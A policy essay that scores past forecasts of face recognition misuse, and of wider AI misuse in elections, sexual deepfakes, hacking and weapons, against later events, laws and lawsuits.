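Forecast 3, that governments would identify people at political rallies and follow them, came true. Moscow's police did this with stored images and linked cameras, much as Woodward described in 2001, and Baltimore's police appear to have made the selective arrests that Franken feared. Neither man said when this would happen. Nobody knows the scale in the United States. In Russia, police have used cameras to help arrest at least hundreds of protesters.

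But Woodward, the ACLU and Franken were writing about American cities, police and the FBI, and the heaviest harm happened in places they did not discuss. The software was no worse in America, but a picture of a demonstrator is more dangerous where holding a placard alone is an offence and no independent judge will throw the case out. In Xinjiang, where the harm was worst, face recognition was also least necessary to it, because the police had already learned most of what they wanted to know from identity cards, phones and home visits.

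The prediction of function creep (forecast 4) was partly right. In every country discussed here with good enough records to tell, systems spread from serious threats to minor offences and agencies linked their databases. Stanley and Steinhardt expected this to happen through small local decisions that nobody debated. It did in New Orleans and in the states that opened their licence photographs to the FBI, but Hungary's parliament voted for it, and a national department gave Mobile Fortify to its agents. Systems were also introduced for reasons other than terrorism, such as finding missing children in Delhi.

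Pender's reassurance about the FBI (forecast 10) also proved partly correct. The searchable photos in the database he described remained almost entirely mug shots, and there is no public proof that the bureau used face recognition to punish people for protesting. But his promise covered only that database when the FBI was already searching others, and the audits meant to catch misuse started years late. His admission that he knew of no rule against using face recognition at political events was a better guide to what followed than his assurances.

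## Whether the warnings changed what happened

Most of the harms that campaigners and senators warned about have happened somewhere. In the United States, though, they came later than the alarm of 2001 suggested, and few cases are known. The warnings may have been exaggerated, or they may have been self-defeating forecasts, which prompt people to prevent what they predict. It is hard to tell which, because a self-defeating forecast looks like a mistaken one afterwards.

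The millennium bug is the best-known example of a warning that may have prevented the harm it predicted. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong, either because the repairs worked or because the danger had been exaggerated. Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and also had few failures, so a lot of the money was probably wasted. But both countries ran American software that its makers had already fixed, so they benefited from repairs they hadn't paid for.

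Comparisons between places that restricted face recognition and places that didn't can mislead. If one state's law makes a company change its product everywhere, neighbouring states benefit too, so the law seems to have achieved nothing. If the law only pushes the activity over the border, the state looks safer while the total harm stays the same.

### Illinois and Texas

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's written consent before it makes a template of their face. People can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or deliberate. Warnings about face recognition had little influence on the law. Legislators were reacting to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay by fingerprint, because nobody knew who might buy its customers' prints.

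Texas passed a similar law in 2009, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it, and the office didn't sue a company under it until 2022. By then, according to EFF, Illinois residents had filed dozens of suits under their state's law, including the one that cost Facebook $650 million. The two laws require much the same thing, so the difference in enforcement is probably due to who can sue.

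Some companies don't offer facial recognition features in Illinois. In 2018 Google did not offer its feature for matching selfies with famous paintings in Illinois or Texas. In December 2025 Amazon launched a feature for its Ring doorbells that recognises regular visitors, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. Both companies offered the same product elsewhere at the same time, and only the law differed, so these cases are among the clearest evidence that the laws affected where companies offered these features.

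These results are modest, however. The Illinois law exempts government agencies, so it does not restrict the immigration agents who scan faces in Chicago. It also relies on the threat of damages, which works best on companies with a lot of money. In 2024 the state weakened the law by limiting people to one payment each instead of one for every scan, after a court ruling exposed the burger chain White Castle to a possible $17 billion in damages.

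### Google, Facebook and the talks of 2015

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that building a face database would cross "the creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to do it. Spak (2011), in *Google*, reports that he added, "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line." This forecast was better than several of the ten because he named the kind of actor as well as the act, though he gave no date. Two weeks later he said Google had already built the technology and withheld it. Simpson (2011), in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, was skeptical because by July Google had bought the face recognition company PittPatt.

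Schmidt may also have held the product back because it was unreliable. According to the Star Tribune, he told an audience in Minnesota that it had a 50 per cent chance of identifying someone photographed from the front who had at least 13 pictures online. A company loses little by withholding a product that fails half the time, and it can take credit for acting on principle. But FindFace soon found plenty of users although it often failed too, so Google could probably have found some as well, and its restraint seems to have been at least partly real.

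The American government tried to turn such restraint into a common standard. In 2014 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, began talks between companies and campaigners on a voluntary code. In June 2015 nine groups, including the ACLU, walked out. They wanted companies to get consent, with some exceptions, before scanning a face and linking it to a name, but the industry would not accept this as a general rule, according to *It's time for an about-face on facial recognition*, an opinion piece by two academics in The Christian Science Monitor. The statement published by EFF (2015) said the talks were unlikely to produce adequate protection.

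Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, who took part in the NTIA's talks on facial recognition standards, complained that trade associations were taking a weaker position than the companies they represented, some of which already left face recognition off unless customers turned it on (CIO, *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*). The NTIA continued the talks without the privacy groups, and in June 2016 the remaining participants agreed on recommendations that did not require consent.

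A stricter code would have made little difference to the worst cases. FindFace was running in Russia by then, and Clearview's founders, who ignored websites' terms of service, would have been unlikely to sign a voluntary code. The companies that took part in the negotiations were mostly ones that already had reasons to be careful.

Facebook went further in November 2021, when it announced that it would shut down its photo-tagging system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, though it kept the software. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules, and it had also just paid the Illinois settlement. That year Andrew Bosworth, the company's technology chief, told staff that naming people by their faces was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

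The restraint ended in 2024, when Meta began using face recognition again to catch scam advertisements that feature celebrities. In January 2026 it put the NameTag code into its glasses app. After WIRED exposed the code, a spokesman called the feature "purely exploratory", according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Families in Illinois and California sued Meta in September, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. In October senators sent the company questions, which Dent describes in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026).

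The internal memo proposing a launch while civil society groups were busy elsewhere is some of the best evidence that critics had mattered, because the company would have had no reason to time a launch around them if it thought their warnings were harmless.

### Clearview in court

The ACLU sued Clearview in Illinois in 2020. In a settlement two years later, the company agreed to stop giving most private businesses and individuals in the United States access to its database, and not to sell access to any Illinois government agency, including the police, for five years. The Illinois law thus protected people nationwide from strangers using Clearview, though not from strangers using PimEyes.

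European regulators had less success, though they had stronger laws. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of nearly €100 million for collecting faces without a legal basis. Clearview replied that European law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in Europe. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint, arguing that the fines had not worked. A British fine of £7.5 million has been disputed in tribunals since 2023. Regulators had more success against Clearview's customers, who were within their jurisdiction. Sweden's regulator fined the national police in 2021 for using the service.

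None of this stopped Clearview from collecting faces. Kashmir Hill told EFF that the company's database had grown from 3 billion faces in January 2020 to 30 billion, and by the company's own count it has more than doubled since. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford to pay cash damages, so in 2025 a judge approved a deal that gave the victims a 23 per cent stake in the company, which means they will receive more if it does well.

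### City bans and how police got round them

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition, more than a year before the public heard of the first wrongful arrest linked to it. The city was acting on warnings, including the ACLU's test of Amazon's software on members of Congress. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts about 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but none in 2022 or 2023. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler still put the total at "more than 20".

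The movement to ban police use of facial recognition stalled when crime rose. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reports that Virginia ended its ban on local police use after a year, and that killings in New Orleans had risen 67 per cent in two years when its police chief asked for a repeal. Clearview hired six lobbyists while Virginia's legislators were rewriting the law, according to Biometric Update. The new law allows only software that NIST has found to make errors no more than 2 per cent of the time in every demographic group. Software can meet such a standard on clear portraits and still fail on a blurred picture from a shop. Legislators could respond to warnings about bias by setting an accuracy standard, but no level of accuracy would have satisfied people who objected to surveillance itself.

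California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the end of 2022, as CPO Magazine had expected. That summer, New Orleans replaced its ban with a rule allowing police to use the software only for 39 violent crimes and only with a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). Project NOLA's live alerts broke even that looser rule, and the group kept sending matches to the state police and federal agencies after city police stopped receiving the alerts, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

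Bans have also failed to stop all police use of facial recognition in cities that kept them. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that in six places officials thought police could still use matches made by other agencies or by businesses. A Pittsburgh councillor pointed out this gap on the day he voted for his city's ban. San Francisco's police asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, according to MacMillan (2024). None produced a match, and the department was not penalized. In March 2024 the city's voters passed a measure that lets police use drones with face recognition, SFist (2024) reports.

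Austin's ban was stricter because it also covers information that officers get from someone else's search. MacMillan found that Austin officers still received at least 13 facial recognition results from police in Leander, a nearby suburb, between May 2022 and January 2024. One Leander officer became known in Austin as the person to ask for these searches.

Thirteen requests is a small number, though. New York's detectives made 7,024 in 2018, and Austin has about a ninth of New York's population. At New York's rate, Austin's police would have made roughly 1,300 in those 20 months, a hundred times as many as MacMillan found. Officers may have sent more requests to forces whose emails nobody has obtained. But even if they made ten times as many as the documents show, the ban would have prevented about nine in ten of the searches expected at New York's rate.

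It is harder to tell whether fewer searches meant fewer innocent people in jail. No police force under a ban made any of the 19 known wrongful arrests, but perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of Americans live in cities with bans, so those cities would probably have had one case or none even without the bans.

Amazon, Microsoft and IBM also stopped selling face recognition to American police in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. Clearview, which had no other business to protect, kept selling to the police.

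### Detroit, Indiana and the European Union

Detroit adopted its rules after people had been wrongly arrested. To settle Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, the city agreed that officers would no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a photo lineup, and that it would review its cases back to 2017. Detroit had three known wrongful arrests in the five and a half years before the settlement, and none are known since. At the old rate, we would expect about one by now, with roughly a one in four chance of none. The rule may well work, but there isn't yet enough evidence from Detroit to prove it.

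Indiana's law, in force since July 2025 (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Eyewitness identification procedures*, 2025), applies one step earlier. If police have used face recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup without other evidence against that person (Indiana Code, *Use of facial recognition technology*). The rule covers the kind of lineup that misled witnesses in the Dillon and Richardson cases, but it would not have helped Kimberlee Williams, because no witness was asked to identify her.

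The penalty for breaking the lineup rules also looks weak. The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025), in the version a Senate committee approved, lets a defendant use a breach as evidence that the witness was mistaken. That helps at trial, but hardly any of the known wrongful arrests led to a trial. Legislators in Florida, where police made several of those arrests, proposed a similar lineup rule in 2026, according to the conservative campaign group Right on Crime.

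Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use. The rules on searching stored images are looser and start later. Campaigners argued that Hungary's Pride law, passed a month after the ban took effect, violated it. Whether it did depends partly on whether checking still pictures taken at a march counts as live use.

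The Act cannot explain why vans like London's are rare on the Continent, because older data protection law and a longer history of objections had already made European governments cautious. France's law for the 2024 Olympics, passed a year before the Act, let police analyse camera footage with AI but excluded face recognition.

### Were the warnings heeded, or early?

Little happened before 2014 mostly because the technology was weak. Tools that let the public identify strangers appeared in Russia in 2016 and in Poland and the United States soon afterwards, all within about three years of the improvement in neural networks, though the three countries had very different laws and campaigners. If warnings had been holding the technology back, it should have arrived years earlier in places where people ignored them, but no such place is known. Schmidt's system, which only half worked, is the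 main evidence that warnings did delay the technology.

Campaigners may even have helped keep legislators calm about face recognition. The ACLU had been saying for years that it didn't work, and Hill recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Your Face Belongs to Us* that her first report on Clearview shocked people partly because they had thought the technology was badly flawed.

The case that the warnings had an effect is stronger after 2014. For a decade neither Google nor Facebook let the public search for a stranger by face, although both could have done so. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) carried Hill's account of executives who were reluctant to release what their engineers had built. Small companies offered face search instead, as Schmidt had predicted, but a search engine that charges $30 a month reaches far fewer people than a free feature on every phone would. The warnings, and the lawsuits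 that followed, seem to have limited the harm in the second forecast without preventing it. They did much less to restrain governments, since an agency that wants to search faces can ask a neighbouring agency or buy from a supplier that doesn't mind the publicity.

Better evidence could settle some of this. Company records would show how accurate the withheld products were when managers decided not to release them, and what reasons the managers gave each other. The lawsuits over Meta's glasses may make some of those records public. For the police, the most useful record would be a log of searches by Austin and every neighbouring force for a few years before and after the ban, naming the force that requested each one. Illinois will provide another test in May 2027, when Clearview's five-year promise not to sell to the state's police runs out. If Illinois forces sign up and wrongful arrests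 follow there, the sales ban was probably preventing some, although at the usual delay the public would not hear of them until 2028.

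## Forecasts of AI misuse since 2018, scored the same way

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, AI companies, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report warns of what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. That period ended in early 2023, so the warnings can now be compared with what happened.

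The researchers called their scenarios illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts", but they made predictions elsewhere. Unless defences improved, they expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were harder to trace. In one scenario that overlaps with face recognition, police arrest a man at work because software has flagged his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs. This software closely resembles the police platform in Xinjiang, which was already running when the researchers wrote.

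### Elections

Brundage and colleagues described realistic videos of leaders saying things they had never said, and personalised messages to voters in swing districts. Others feared that fakes would decide elections, and the example they cite most often is Slovakia's election in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes. His party came second after a close campaign, but nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or changed their minds because of it. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was making it worse.

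Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested these fears in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every 2024 case in WIRED's worldwide database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to greet voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone without AI could have made something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. Someone in India made the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his own defeat just by cutting the word "not" from a speech. In one collection of misinformation about the American election, fakes made without AI were seven times as common as those made with it.

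The two authors argue that making a lie was never the hard part, because a liar also needs an audience, and the people most likely to believe him already agree with him. The best-known American fake of 2024 fits this argument. A street magician cloned President Biden's voice for a call telling people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary, which took 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. AI had made such a fake perhaps a hundred times cheaper, yet hardly anybody did the same. The $6 million fine faced by the consultant who hired him may also have put people off. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) favours that explanation over cost or distribution, because it found that political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risk.

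Like the lists of wrongful arrests, WIRED's database leaves out cases that nobody discovered, such as a fake that spreads through private messages and fools everybody who sees it.

By 2026 AI was no longer rare in American campaigns. Groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), which implies spending of about $60,000 or less in 2024. Figures in Franz and Ridout (2026), *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, work out at nearly half a million dollars per advertisement, so a fake that costs almost nothing to make is still expensive to show to voters. More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have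 poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

Two weeks before the vote, Axios ran the headline *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups had run 90 per cent of the AI advertisements, and Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Texas Senate race. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that party strategists thought they were still learning how to use the technology.

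The election result alone can't show that the advertisements failed, because a party that expects to lose may try harder and might otherwise have lost by more. Better evidence comes from a 2018 study in which the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that contact and advertising in American general elections changed almost nobody's vote. An AI advertisement would have to work far better than ordinary ones to decide an election, and nobody has shown that it does.

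### Sexual images

Late in 2017, Reddit users began putting the faces of actresses into pornographic videos. Brundage and colleagues, who were then finishing their report, gave these "deepfakes" one paragraph. They treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting video evidence, and thought a crackdown by websites had probably slowed the spread. They did not discuss the harm to the women in them.

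Other people saw that harm immediately. The journalist Samantha Cole, who broke the story, wrote about the women in the videos. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron discussed sexual exploitation in their 2018 paper "Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security". In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that detected deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. By 2023 a similar company had counted about 96,000, 98 per cent of them pornographic.

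Children are now among the victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, recorded 13 AI-made videos of child abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. UNICEF estimated in early 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual images in the previous year. In January 2026, after X let users edit photographs with its chatbot Grok, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

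Some of the largest figures on AI misuse measure something else. The American clearing house for reports of child abuse images received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it had collected for training AI. Quoting that total as a count of AI-generated images would be a mistake like the OECD's when it recorded the Harvard students' demonstration as a real deployment.

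Even without that total, the rise is steep, and Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about elections helps to explain it, though they treat sexual images as a separate and real danger. Someone spreading political lies needs a large audience, while a boy who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only the class group chat. Anyone skilled with editing software could have made such a picture twenty years ago, but few teenagers had the skill or would have paid somebody hundreds of dollars to do it. AI removed that obstacle, which was the main one for these images but had hardly mattered in elections.

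### Hacking and fraud

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no documented cyberattack that used AI, but they cited a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents at a security conference expected one within a year. Criminals then had to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and studying one victim to write a convincing message. Brundage and colleagues themselves expected AI to let criminals send convincing, personalised messages to many people.

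*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also suggested that software might eventually impersonate someone on a video call. In January 2024, an employee at the engineering firm Arup's Hong Kong office paid out about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else, including a senior executive, was a deepfake.

Evidence of AI in ordinary hacking took longer to accumulate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A year later *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a much more common kind of attack. Alexander Martin (2026) quotes its main points in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Since September, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks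 by people using AI agents with cheap, openly available models. The agents work quickly and search exhaustively, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

This is close to what Brundage and colleagues meant by an expansion of existing threats, although it came more than three years after their period ended. It doesn't match their other expectations, because the NCSC describes no new kind of attack and says the agents are noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. A week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about the most advanced models, so it clearly expects threats beyond cheap tools and old weaknesses.

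The agency gave no number of attacks, and the timing of its statements shows how far a record can lag behind events. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November the agency's chief executive forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses that AI was uncovering. Three weeks later the agency said the rise in attacks had begun in September.

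NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, by November 2028. This forecast is more precise than any of the ten about face recognition because it names the harm, the target and a date. Its weak point is the phrase "AI-powered", since nearly every attacker may be using AI for something by then.

### Mass-casualty weapons

Brundage and colleagues' chapter on physical attacks is about drones and robots. They thought the worst harms, such as an attack on a site holding weapons of mass destruction, were the least likely, because the owners of such sites have the most to lose and would adopt new defences first.

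Governments now worry more that AI will teach an untrained person to make a pathogen or a nerve agent. Dario Amodei, one of the 26 authors and now the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk that AI would supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026, and the public record contains no mass-casualty attack in which AI supplied such knowledge.

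Amodei was forecasting an ability, however, which can exist before anyone uses it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for a large group of governments, says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It also says that it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. One trial published in early 2026 gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the kinds of task needed to build a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

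The absence of attacks is only slight evidence against the warning, because such attacks were rare before AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its anthrax failed, and its nerve gas killed about a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. If the chance of a successful mass-casualty attack had been 1 per cent a year before AI, and AI had raised it to 10 per cent, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of five years without an attack, compared with 95 per cent without AI. Five such years would be nowhere near enough to dismiss the warning.

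| Question | Elections | Sexual images | Hacking and fraud | Mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Many fakes, as forecast; no election shown to have turned on one | Abuse of women and children, which Brundage and colleagues overlooked | Familiar attacks made cheaper and faster, as forecast; few new kinds | None on record |
| Done by whom? | Largely campaigns and their allies | Private individuals, including classmates | Criminals and states, as forecast | Not applicable |
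| By what mechanism? | Mostly paid advertising | Cheap apps and general chatbots | AI agents using old weaknesses; faked calls | Not applicable |
| When? | Heavy American use only in 2026 | Already happening in 2017 | Fraud by 2024; marked rise in hacking in 2026 | Ability disputed after Amodei's three years |
| On what scale? | Large spending, no measured effect | Probably millions of victims | Unknown | Not applicable |
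| Mark so far | Wrong about deciding votes | Borne out for Cole, Chesney and Citron | Partly borne out | Too early to mark |

### Warnings in other fields

The European Environment Agency has made the best-known case for heeding warnings. Its two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013, contain more than thirty case studies, mostly of chemicals, medicines and pollution. In one, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. The cases show that delay can be terrible, but they can't show how often warnings are right, because the editors mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real.

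In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They found only four in which regulators had acted against a danger that proved not to exist, among them the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. Many of the others were real risks or still undecided. People who favour precaution often quote this result, but it measures how often governments acted needlessly. A measure of how often warnings are wrong would also need to count alarms that led to no regulation, which Hansen's team put in a separate category.

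Kapoor and Narayanan list several such alarms. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, partly for fear of misinformation, and in 2023 newspapers expected a flood of it after Meta released its LLaMA model. Kapoor and Narayanan found no sign of large-scale persuasion from either model. In 1912, worries about retouched photographs led to a US bill against editing a picture without its subject's consent, but it did not pass the Senate.

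A few forecasters have scored their own predictions. In a short piece for *The Millennium Whole Earth Catalog*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1994) asked how the next decade would affect privacy. He listed eight technologies, including computers that scan faces in large crowds "to locate persons of interest". In a note added in 2020, he admitted one miss. He had expected medical records to move to a smart card, but they moved to the cloud.

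He scored his own forecasts generously. He had expected commercial satellites that could show an object the size of a baseball, but the best on sale in 2020 could make out details of about 30 centimetres. He credited himself with anticipating Amazon's Alexa, although his forecast covered the next ten years and Alexa appeared after twenty. He did not score his closing paragraph on subliminal messages, "microwave harassment" and mind control. His face-scanning forecast was good, and he made it seven years before faces were scanned at the Super Bowl, but a reader in 1994 could not have known that it would prove more accurate than the one about microwaves.

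### Early forecasts and late ones

Many of the warnings of 2001 came more than a decade before software could do what they described. Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress instead. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

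Todd also scored his own forecasts, but he had given numbers to a forecasting panel in advance, so his readers can check his scores against them, which Marx's readers cannot do. His forecasts covered AI's capabilities and revenue, not its misuse. He notes that large effects on employment and economic output have not appeared, as most forecasters expected.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were close on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Even so, the NCSC did not report a marked rise in real attacks until autumn 2026. Similarly, the first known wrongful arrest involving face recognition came about five years after neural networks had made the software accurate. Maneesha Mithal made her forecast when the software was nearly ready, whereas campaigners in 2001 were reacting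 to a product that didn't work.

### Two readings of the face recognition record

People who want governments to act on present warnings can make a strong case from face recognition. Early critics identified real harms, and none of the three reassurances held up completely. Some of the harm is permanent, because Clearview's customers can't be made to forget people they have already identified. Acting early also had few drawbacks. Illinois passed its biometric law in 2008, six years before the software worked well, and the law later proved strong enough to restrain both Facebook and Clearview. If the legislature had waited for proof, it would have had to write the law against companies that already depended on the product. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that disagreement among experts was no reason to put off precautions.

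Knowing about a harm isn't enough to write a good law, which weakens this case. A law built on Franken's forecast, for example, would have missed the known wrongful arrests. The Illinois law avoided this problem because its consent rule didn't depend on a particular forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity, and that the main defences against misuse belong where people use AI rather than inside the models. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketing department from a thief, but a spam filter or a bank's fraud check can often stop the thief.

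Much of the face recognition record supports them. Authorities in London and Moscow both scan crowds, but Londoners can challenge the police in an independent court. According to Angela Lipps's lawsuit, two neighbouring police forces drew opposite conclusions from the face search that identified her. The NCSC's advice to organisations consists mostly of things they should already have been doing. On this view, a government that focused on restricting models would neglect the warrants, audits and software updates that determine who gets hurt.

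Their argument is weakest where no institution stands between the tool and the victim. No police chief could have trained the Dvach users who hunted down women with FindFace, and by the time a school punishes a boy for making a sexual image, the class has seen it. In both cases the harm followed within months of the tool becoming easy to get, which suggests the tool mattered a great deal. Institutions can still help afterwards, for instance through a 2025 American law that makes websites remove such sexual images within 48 hours of a complaint.

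### Where the comparison breaks

Face recognition has a single function, so the Illinois legislature could name it in a statute, and a critic in 2012 could quickly list most of its likely misuses. A general model can be used to write advertisements, find flaws in software and edit photographs, and Brundage and colleagues had already pointed out that a program that finds flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Restricting a general model therefore blocks more legitimate uses, and forecasts of its misuse are harder to score. When people have made hundreds of warnings about one technology, some will come true by luck, so a list of the ten best-remembered ones would prove very little about how accurate the warnings were.

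AI is also moving faster than facial recognition did. Congress had almost four years to act between Mithal's testimony and FindFace, and it didn't. FrontierMath scores rose from 40 to 94 per cent in about nine months. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's ban on scraping faces took effect in February 2025. A rule that takes that long will be aimed at models several generations old. If misuse of AI takes 11 months to become public, as the typical wrongful arrest did, the public will be judging systems that most people have stopped using. Speed also helps defenders. The NCSC's chief executive noted that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

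The comparison with facial recognition is least useful for rare catastrophes. Detroit's police wrongly arrested three people before the city changed its rules, which was awful for them but left time to learn. Nobody can learn that way from an engineered epidemic. Forecasters can still test the steps that would have to come first, such as a novice completing the laboratory work with a chatbot's help. Researchers could repeat the trial of 153 people with each new generation of models and publish a forecast of the result beforehand.
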